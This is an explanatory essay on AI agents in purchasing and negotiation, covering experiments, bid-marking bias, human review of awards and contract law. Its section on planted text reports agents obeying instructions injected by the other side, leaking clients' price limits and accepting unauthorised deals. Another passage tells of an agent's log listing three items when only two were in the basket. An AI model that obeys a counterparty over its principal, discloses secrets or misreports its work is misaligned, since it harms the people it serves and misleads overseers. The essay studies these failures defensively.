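Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested agents with real goods and real owners. In December 2025 it recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. As Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes, an agent for each person then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system for a week. The agents never went back to their owners for approval. (Anthropic notes that this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.)

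Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged their belongings after only one run, an all-Opus one that produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

People represented by Opus, the stronger agent, did better on most measures than people represented by Haiku. They completed about two more deals each. For items that sold in more than one run, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are roughly a fifth of the median price of $12 and about an eighth of the average price of $20. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when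 represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

The owners barely noticed the difference between deals made by Opus and deals made by Haiku. On a seven-point fairness scale, where each end meant that the deal favoured one side, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near the middle, so these numbers don't prove that every deal looked fair. But the owners' other answers also suggest that they saw little difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

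Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a purchasing agent. A company could be losing a tenth of the value of its small contracts while its staff think the software is doing well. The small suppliers who told Walmart they liked its bot likewise had no way to find out what terms another agent would have got them.

The participants were volunteers from one company trading household goods with colleagues, so the price gap may not be the same size in a market for cardboard boxes. Anthropic repeated the main comparison in *Project Swap* (September 2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did.

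### Tone and instructions

A much larger experiment had the opposite design, with one model and hundreds of sets of instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent bargain with every other. In the chair sales, the agents negotiated only the price. The lease and the job offer had several terms, so each side could concede on those it cared about least. Liang and Xu report that the competition eventually reached 182,812 negotiations between agents written by 286 people. The analysis published in 2025 covers about 120,000 of them, from 253 entrants.

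Friendly agents reached agreement more often, which is why they earned more for themselves overall in the lease and job negotiations. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, friendly agents earned less and domineering ones earned more.

A company renegotiating with thousands of small suppliers one at a time mainly needs to keep talks from breaking off, because its terms with a supplier don't improve if they do. A company with five bids for one contract still has four if a bidder walks away, so an agent that pushes hard is less of a risk. A firm that uses the same instructions for both jobs may get poor results in one of them.

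This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding about instructions. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no significant benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for their higher initial asking prices. Sample size may be part of the explanation, since an effect that is clear in 120,000 negotiations could easily go undetected among 69 volunteers. The contestants also refined their instructions over several rounds, while Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes.

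The number in an instruction may also matter more than its tone. The asking price affected the results in Project Deal, and the discount factor affected them in Liang and Xu's game. A purchasing department would probably improve its agent more by working on its target prices than by adjusting the agent's tone.

All the agents in the published analysis ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that captured the smallest share of the gains in Liang and Xu's experiment. Some winning tactics may have worked because the opponents were weak. One such tactic was prompt injection, and stronger models may react differently to it.

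### Ranking several options

Agents in these bargaining experiments mostly deal with one counterpart at a time. But an agent that decides who wins a bid has to rank several offers, and it can only do this well if it has information about what the buyer wants.

In a small test in Project Swap, each agent chatted with a person for about five minutes, then ranked ten books for them. The person ranked the same books separately, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people's tastes, not because they traded badly. In Project Deal, an agent had bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

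Buying departments normally give their software much more information than that, including a specification, scoring weights and a list of approved suppliers, so it has less to guess than it would about a person's taste in novels. But as with the snowboard, an agent can still find the cheapest pump that meets the specification without knowing that the factory already has three in a storeroom. A better model with the same information would make the same mistake.

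A market with rivals on both sides is closer to real purchasing. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament of negotiating programs that includes such a market. A language model acts for a freight carrier or a shipper and competes for business with three other programs on its own side. The nine models are versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small enough to run on a researcher's own machines. A model that repeatedly fails to answer within 90 seconds forfeits the day. The scores therefore partly measure hardware speed, and they may not apply to a company that rents a large model from OpenAI or Google.

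Whether the agents negotiate freely or a fixed rule decides who deals with whom may matter as much as the model. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared the two in markets where each participant can have only one partner. They framed the same problem as hiring, high-school admissions and nursery places. One of the rules was deferred acceptance, which would work like this for suppliers and contracts:

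1. Each supplier applies for the contract it wants most.
2. Each buyer provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others.
3. The rejected suppliers apply for their next choice, and buyers may drop an applicant for a better one.
4. When no supplier has anywhere left to apply, the provisional choices become final.

If everyone reports their rankings honestly, the result is what economists call stable, meaning that no buyer and supplier would both rather have each other than the partner they got. Hoshino and colleagues found that markets run by fixed rules were generally more stable and efficient than markets where agents negotiated freely. The agents also reported their rankings honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

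This supports the auction model that Walmart and Maersk use, but only indirectly, because the experiments were about matching pairs and had no mixed criteria such as price and warranty. Agents' honesty also varied between rules in ways that the theory doesn't predict, so a company can't assume that agents will behave well under a rule just because they should in theory.

### Small biases in the marking

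A language model that marks bids may favour the first bid it reads, a confident style, or text that resembles its own writing, regardless of the bids' merits. In the earlier example, B beat A by about half a point, and quality counted for 40% of the total. If the model gave A an extra 1.4 marks out of 100 for quality because it read A first, A would win.

Random variation can do the same. Suppose the model's quality marks for a bid vary between readings with a standard deviation of three marks, so that about two readings in three fall within three marks of the average. A would then beat B in about 37% of competitions, although B is better on average. Marking each bid ten times and averaging the results would reduce this to about 15%. Repetition doesn't remove a bias, though, because a model that always reads A first and favours the first bid it reads will favour A every time.

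A firm can test an agent for bias towards the first bid, without knowing which bid is best, by asking it to choose between two copies of one bid under different supplier names. The firm changes the names and their order from trial to trial. In about 95% of 100-trial tests, an agent without this bias will choose the first copy 40 to 60 times. An agent that chooses it 70 times probably has the bias. The simplest remedy is to run every competition in several orders, so that each bid takes each place equally often, and to refer the decision to a person if the winner changes.

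To test the effect of style, a member of staff can rewrite a polished bid in plain language, keeping every fact, price and promise, and have the model mark both versions. The gap between the average marks shows how much a bidder can gain by hiring a better writer, or by using the same language model as the buyer. Style may sway human evaluators too, but to test them the firm would need to give the two versions to different people.

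Accepting offers as they arrive is a separate problem, and it can cost more than any bias in scoring bids. Suppose five suppliers would quote prices spread evenly at random between $90,000 and $110,000. The first quote to arrive will average $100,000 and the lowest $93,333, so an agent that takes the first acceptable quote pays about $6,700 more than the lowest price, on average. Oracle's award assistant avoids this by making no award until bidding has closed. An agent that messages suppliers one at a time needs an equivalent rule, such as a minimum number of quotes and a fixed deadline.

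### Text planted by a bidder

Bidders also have a motive to influence the software deliberately, and some may try prompt injection.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this succeeds in negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits and private sales. Each agent acted for a simulated client who had specified what it could accept, what it had to ask about first and what it had to keep secret. The other side followed a script, and in some scenarios its messages instructed the agent to reveal personal details or accept an offer. Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download, on 1,435 scenarios each.

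The 17 models followed the planted instructions between 5% and 57% of the time, with a simple average of 34%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model and the best overall at serving its client, followed them in 25% of cases. Planted instructions raised the rate at which agents broke their duties by 16 percentage points, while ordinary pressure from false deadlines and invented legal limits hardly changed it. Larger models were not reliably better.

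Competitive bidding gives such attempts more openings because any of the bidders can make them. If one supplier in 20 tries it (an invented figure) and one attempt in three works, a negotiation with one supplier would go wrong in this way about 1.7% of the time, and a competition with five bidders about 8% of the time. These estimates may not apply to choosing a winner, because Liu's tests counted disclosures and unauthorised acceptances, not awards to the wrong bidder, and a model that gives away a passport number might still rank five bids correctly.

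A supplier may be able to sway an AI agent without hidden text. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. This is weak evidence about purchasing systems, because the agent was selling and the journalists were doing it for fun. But bidders who negotiate with an agent before it chooses a winner have the same chance to persuade it.

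Some of Liu's other results apply to purchasing even when nobody plants anything. Agents told the other side their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one test, adding a single sentence that revealed the limit cut a simple rule-based negotiator's share of the available gain from 70% to nothing. Competition gives a buyer some protection, because a bidder who learns the budget still has to beat the other bids, but the buyer loses that protection when there is only one serious bidder.

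When the client tightened its limit during a negotiation, 13% of the agreements made afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. So if a purchasing department lowers its maximum price during a negotiation, the agent may still agree to pay more than the new maximum.

In Liu's test, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. This probably overstates how often today's best systems would fail. Liu turned reasoning off or kept it low, and tested no models above 120 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The scripted opponent was also better at exploiting a disclosed limit than current language models usually are. But a rule-based program with the same information met the test's standard in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model, so the agents had a fair chance of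 success.

Liu also tried several protections on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Ordinary software that checked every binding step prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, which supports keeping limits outside the model. The software had no effect on disclosures because it didn't read the messages. Another set of instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

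Checking binding steps would not stop a planted sentence from raising a bidder's quality mark, because an award to the wrong bidder can still be within every limit. A buyer could have the software mark each bid separately, so that text in one bid cannot affect another's marks, and could have a person handle any bid that contains instructions to an AI model. The buyer could also state in the invitation that it will reject such bids, which would at least give honest suppliers a reason not to copy dishonest ones.

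### Errors in real awards

None of these experiments measures how often an agent picks the wrong winner in real competitions. Walmart and Pactum's published results for their negotiating software cover savings, agreement rates and processing times, but a company can do very well on all three while regularly choosing the second-best bidder.

Some of an agent's errors are easy to count. If it reads $5,000 a month as $5,000 in total, or overlooks a missing certificate, someone can find the mistake by checking the documents. Poor judgements of quality are harder to count, because the company only sees how the winner performs. If the winner delivers three weeks late, the company can't tell whether a losing bidder would have been on time or even later.

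Comparing the agent's choices with past human decisions is a sensible start, but the agent may be right when the two disagree. Suppose buyers are wrong 4% of the time and the agent 5%, for unrelated reasons. They will disagree in about 9% of competitions, and the agent will be right in more than two-fifths of those. A firm that counted every disagreement as the agent's mistake would put the agent's error rate at nearly double the true figure.

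Instead, the firm could rerun 1,000 old competitions with the agent and ask experienced buyers to judge the 90 or so disagreements, without telling them which choice was the agent's. That takes far less time than judging all 1,000 again. It misses cases in which the agent and the original buyer made the same mistake, so the reviewers should also judge a small sample of the agreements. The firm should use old competitions that the agent's model could not have learned about in training.

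A firm with many small contracts could also check whether the agent's preferred bidders perform better after the award. When two bids are nearly tied, the firm loses little by picking the winner at random. If it does this often enough, it can compare how the agent's preferred bidders perform with how the runners-up do. It would need nearly 700 contracts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between late delivery rates of 10% and 15%.

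Even a careful measurement applies only to the model and purchases the firm tested. In Liang and Xu's game, the rate of loss-making contracts ranged from zero to 19.2% across models sold by the same three companies, so the error rate of another firm's agent would be a poor guide to whether human review is worth its cost. If a vendor replaces the model inside its product, the firm can rerun the 1,000 old competitions on the new model.

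## Whether human reviewers catch bad awards

A firm that knows how often its agent picks the wrong bidder still has to measure the catch rate, which is the share of those mistakes that a human reviewer would notice and correct. This rate can be surprisingly low, and reviewers sometimes replace a good choice with a worse one.

Suppose price counts for 65% in the earlier competition between A, B and C, so that A should win. A's safety certificate is on page 40 of its bid. The agent overlooks it, disqualifies A and sends B to a manager for approval. The manager sees a reputable supplier with good references and a fair price of $110,000. She can't find the mistake by checking B's bid, because the agent made it when reading A's bid, and her screen shows only the winner.

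Even if she could open all three bids, she might need several hours to mark them again, and she may have 60 other awards waiting. She may also expect more blame for overruling the agent than for following it. If she approves B and it delivers late, she can say she followed the system's recommendation, but if she switches to A and A delivers late, people will ask why she thought she knew better. Laboratory experiments don't reproduce this pressure well, because their participants usually have no job at stake.

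Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A manager who approves a plainly wrong price makes an error of commission, while the manager who never learns about A's certificate makes an error of omission. Most experiments test only errors of commission.

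### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

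The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. If those people corrected a fifth of the AI's mistakes, they must also have overturned about 13% of its right answers. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help from an AI that was also 73% accurate.

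This is a concern for a firm that buys an agent because it chooses better than the firm's buyers, then asks those same buyers to approve its choices. The systems studied are fairly similar to that arrangement, since a person made the final decision in over 95% of them. But an approver who can only accept an award or send it back can't harm or improve the result as much as someone who can pick a different answer.

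The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis, and found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it, but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure may change. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one purchasing department.

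Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule an agency could satisfy by having somebody click a button. Others left the final decision to human discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human input, but none included a standard for judging whether a review was meaningful. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies required. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

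Green's second objection was that a weak review can be worse than none if it persuades people to adopt a bad system. A purchasing director who would never let an untested agent award contracts might accept the same agent if a person had to approve its choices. Green proposed that agencies should have to publish evidence that the algorithm and the human review both work, and win public approval, before using either. He also cited a counterexample, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His article predates today's AI agents, but a firm could easily follow his main proposal by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

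### Catch rates in recent experiments

One of the largest direct tests comes from Anthropic, which wanted to replace human approvals in Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. The agent normally asks the user to approve its commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

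The testers were working in a practice environment, where deleting a file had no consequences for them, and a buyer might take more care with an employer's money. Fatigue may also not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, since people who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click quickly anyway. But an inflated quality score is much harder to spot than the command, which was clearly dangerous and right in front of the testers.

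Expert reviewers catch more of an AI's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. In 12 of 40 cases, the researchers had the AI suggest a wrong rating. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Most of these readers could have given the correct rating without the AI's suggestion.

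The table uses these rates in the earlier review formula, with the same assumptions that the agent errs 5% of the time and a review costs $90.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations caught | Contract value above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Software testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | Never pays |
| Software testers early in a session | 17% | $240,000 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | $175,000 |
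| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | $50,000 |

Hiring is somewhat like choosing a supplier. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each set of five. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

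Wilson and colleagues deliberately used work histories of similar quality, so the 90% is better evidence of how a recommendation settles a close contest, such as the one between A and B, than of how often people miss mistakes. Wilson told HR Dive that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". An agent's preference for the first bid it reads would hardly ever be obvious from a single award.

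Long agent tasks create another problem for reviewers, who often check the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to supervise a web agent. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. In ten of the 12 completed attempts, the person and the agent ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant used the agent to order pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but only two were in the basket.

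Reviewers may not know that they have stopped checking. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe being less careful with an agent but didn't necessarily recognise it at the time. Similarly, the owners in Project Deal didn't notice that they had got worse deals. A firm therefore learns little by asking its approvers whether they read the bids.

These rates probably apply best to awards with errors of fact, such as a misread price, where the reviewer can look up the right answer. With errors of judgement, it may be impossible to say what the reviewer should have caught. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is hard to prove when people disagree about the true outcome. If a manager approves the agent's quality score of 85 for B when an evaluator would have given 83, she may have been careless, or she may have agreed with the score.

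### Overruling the right choice

In the earlier formula, the reviewer catches 40% of wrong awards and overturns 1% of right ones. If the agent gets 20 awards out of 1,000 wrong, he corrects eight of them but also overturns about ten of the 980 right ones. He probably thinks all 18 interventions were catches, but more than half were mistakes.

In some experiments, too much distrust of AI is a larger problem than too much trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants identified something themselves, then received advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

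*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, describes an experiment that looks more like an award. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real applicants. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Two-thirds of the professionals also got an AI's grades for both applicants.

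They chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the overall grades were two points apart. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with the AI's help earned no more than those without it.

Some of the overruling was favouritism. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and these preferences influenced their choices just as much with the AI as without it. An AI that favoured men still made them less likely to choose women, so the advice could pass on the AI's bias even though it didn't improve the decisions. If buyers behave similarly, a manager who likes the current supplier will keep choosing it even after seeing the agent's scores. But these professionals were choosing strangers for a one-off payment, and a buyer may have better reasons to overrule the agent, such as a supplier's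 record.

Favouritism could do the most damage when bids are nearly tied, which is when firms are most likely to ask for human judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lending systems that refer doubtful cases to a person. That person may refuse applicants whom the model would have accepted, and if such refusals are more common for one race or sex, the referral leaves those applicants worse off. Sending near-tied bids to a manager has the same weakness, because it is hard to show that the manager was wrong to prefer the incumbent by half a point.

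Other studies show people improving on an AI's choices. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommended candidates produced shortlists that were fairer by gender than the AI's own. On a scale where higher is fairer, the AI scored at most 0.699, the reviewed shortlists 0.791 and recruiters' own searches 0.813. These scores don't measure the quality of the people chosen.

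Supervision may also help against tricks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising a web agent fell for manipulative page designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, often by stopping the agent as soon as it behaved unexpectedly, for instance when it didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping leaves the job undone, but for an award the delay usually does little harm, because the buyer can hold the order for a day and look at the bids.

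Some reviewers may also be much better than the average suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, reports that judges often override the algorithm and that some judges outperform it. A firm could look for buyers who outperform its AI agent and have them approve awards, whatever their rank.

### What makes a review better

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people over-rely on an AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. In purchasing, the manager would mark the quality sections before seeing the agent's marks. Reading the bids would take most of the time that the agent was supposed to save, so the method suits large contracts. Her first marks could also be used to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes doing this by counting the cases in which a person changes a correct first answer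 to the machine's wrong one.

Reviewers who score bids before seeing the agent's recommendation may be more likely to overturn good awards. The participants from the Military Academy and the public also answered before they saw any advice, and most of their errors came from sticking to their own answers. The order may not have caused this, but a firm that has reviewers score first should count the good awards they overturn as well as the bad ones they catch.

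Reviewers can't judge an award without seeing the runner-up, but showing them the runner-up and the margin may not be enough. It wasn't in Gaudeul's experiment, where the professionals saw both applicants side by side, with a grade for each characteristic. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

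Research on explanations is similarly mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. One likely reason is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer would need only seconds to check a link to the page where the agent looked for A's certificate, but longer to check a fluent paragraph on why B's delivery plan deserves 85. The screen should also list every disqualified bidder and the reason, because reviewers would otherwise not see an error in a loser's file.

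Planting errors, as suggested earlier, would give a firm a usable estimate of the share of bad awards its reviewers catch. If it plants 100 errors and the true catch rate is 40%, the estimate will usually be within ten percentage points of that rate. The firm must make sure that no planted award becomes a real order. It is less certain that planting errors also makes reviewers more attentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

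Rewards may work better than instructions. In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing incentives significantly reduced over-reliance on AI and improved results. A firm that pays reviewers for each planted error they find would also need to deduct money when they reject good awards. Otherwise, reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

The effort of rejecting an award also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form and a meeting, a firm should expect few rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the system should not hurt the career of someone whose employer measures how many cases they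 clear.

The case for limiting how many awards each person reviews rests mostly on Anthropic's figures. If a clerk approved 200 awards in a day and caught 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% in the rest, the average would be 8%, too low for review to be worth its cost on any contract under the earlier assumptions. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of individual commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones, though plans may just deserve more objections. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, as *Stuck on Suggestions* notes, so a daily limit that kept the same ten minutes per award might not achieve much.

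Fewer reviews also leave more awards unchecked. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a platform and its sellers exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The harm fell by 9% when consumers ignored the agent 10% of the time and picked the best product themselves, and by 59% when they did so half the time. The simulated consumers never made a mistake, so real ones would presumably do worse.

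Two reviewers who see the same screen tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 40%, together they will usually catch less than the 64% they would catch if their misses were unrelated. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only six of the 116 (about 5%) that the check missed. People and software had trouble with the same commands, and two managers' misses would probably overlap at least as much. Each manager may also be less careful because the other is checking. A second reviewer is likely to add more by doing a different job, such as reading the losing bids without knowing which bid the agent chose.

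Similarly, in the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement. A firm might have its staff mark the delivery plans while software checks the certificates and does the arithmetic, so that nobody has to review a finished award from scratch.

### Deterrence and know-how

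Someone can accept all these catch rates and still favour human approval. HIIG, a German research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Its argument concerns how people and systems work together in lending and doesn't include a catch rate. Two other arguments for human approval would apply even if reviewers caught very few bad awards.

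People behave better when they know somebody will look, so even a low catch rate may be enough to discourage repeated abuse. Suppose an employee tilts one competition a month towards a friend's company, and the reviewer has a 13.6% chance of noticing each time. If the chances are independent, the reviewer has an 83% chance of noticing at least once in a year. Even if the chance each time is only 5%, the chance over a year is 46%, which might worry anyone who could lose their career if caught.

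But the chances of catching each bad award may not be independent. A reviewer who overlooks a trick once will probably overlook it again, and the employee will learn what she checks. The reviewer may also have friends of her own among the bidders. Favouritism in the scoring weights or the invitation list would not show in the winning bid, which may be all she sees.

The experiments on review can't show how strong the deterrent is, because the researchers planted the errors and nobody had a motive to hide anything. A firm could find out more by announcing that it will review the weights and invitation lists in half its purchasing categories, chosen at random. It could then compare the two halves by how often staff change the weights late or leave out a qualified supplier.

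The other argument is that approving awards keeps knowledge of prices and suppliers in the firm, so someone can take over if the agent fails. This depends on whether the approver evaluates each award. *Looks Fine to Me* cites earlier research in warning that people who repeatedly accept an agent's output without evaluating it have fewer chances to learn and become less prepared to catch subtle errors. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work on office tasks in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Neither result concerns buyers, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

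Clicking "approve" on 50 awards a day is unlikely to preserve much of the buyers' expertise. Having them decide some small awards themselves would probably do more, and the firm could test this by occasionally switching the agent off for a day.

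## Who answers for an award the agent makes

If an agent with a $50,000 spending limit awards a $500,000 contract, the firm will want to know whether the contract binds it, who bears the loss if it does, and which of its staff should answer for the mistake. These questions have to be settled separately, because a contract may bind a firm whose staff did nothing wrong, and a manager may deserve blame even if the firm later gets out of the contract.

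### Why the award counts as the firm's own act

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. The agent owes the principal duties, such as being loyal and staying within the authority given, and the principal can sue an agent who breaks them. A supplier may also be able to sue a human buyer who claimed authority she didn't have. Suing a program would be pointless, because it has no money and cannot agree to duties. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law therefore takes the view that a computer program cannot be an agent, though people often speak of an AI agent as a kind of employee.

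Courts and legislators mostly treat the program as a tool of the firm that uses it, so if the program accepts a bid, the firm has accepted it. (Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar line on officials who act through AI.)

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website correctly said that passengers could not apply after travelling. The tribunal member called the argument "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada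 had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages.

The case concerned careless advice to a consumer, and other courts do not have to follow it. But a purchasing agent also sends messages that people rely on. If the agent mistakenly tells a supplier that its bid has won, and the supplier buys $20,000 of steel, the supplier might claim that cost from the firm even though no contract existed. The claim would be harder to make if the invitation had warned that only a purchase order counts, because relying on the message would then look less reasonable.

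California has since ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company sued over harm from AI that it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took proper care or that something else caused the harm.

Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, so that suppliers could sue them. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised that option in a discussion paper in July 2025 but did not recommend it. An AI system would also need assets or insurance to pay a supplier who won a case against it.

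### The American statute

In the United States, the main rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* names New York as the exception, but a federal law, E-SIGN, covers many of the same matters there.

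Section 14 of the Act covers automated transactions. The first two rules below use the wording in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, and the third uses Ohio's version, from Trellis' *Automated transaction*.

1. Two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the resulting terms.
2. A program and a person can form a contract, for instance when the person does something that he is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the program complete the deal.
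3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

A supplier's salesman who clicks "confirm" on the buying agent's offer has therefore probably made a contract. The buying firm cannot escape it merely because none of its staff looked at the award. According to a document from the Alaska Legislature, the Act "is NOT a general contracting statute" and leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged, so the firm can still argue fraud, mistake or lack of authority.

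Section 10, on errors, helps people more than it helps firms with faulty software. If the salesman types $50 instead of $500 and the agent's form gives him no chance to correct it, he can get out of the deal as long as he reports the mistake promptly and has not benefited from it. A firm whose agent types the wrong number has no such right and usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Some lawyers doubt that a firm can intend a contract whose terms a language model chose. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. A firm that tells its agent to "find some decent pumps" does show less intent to buy a particular pump than a firm whose software applies fixed weights. But suppliers see only the invitation and the award. If vague instructions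 released the firm from the contract, suppliers would bear the risk of a prompt they couldn't see, and firms would have a reason to write vaguer prompts.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting also attributes a program's acts to its user by default. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish, and has since published a guide to it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

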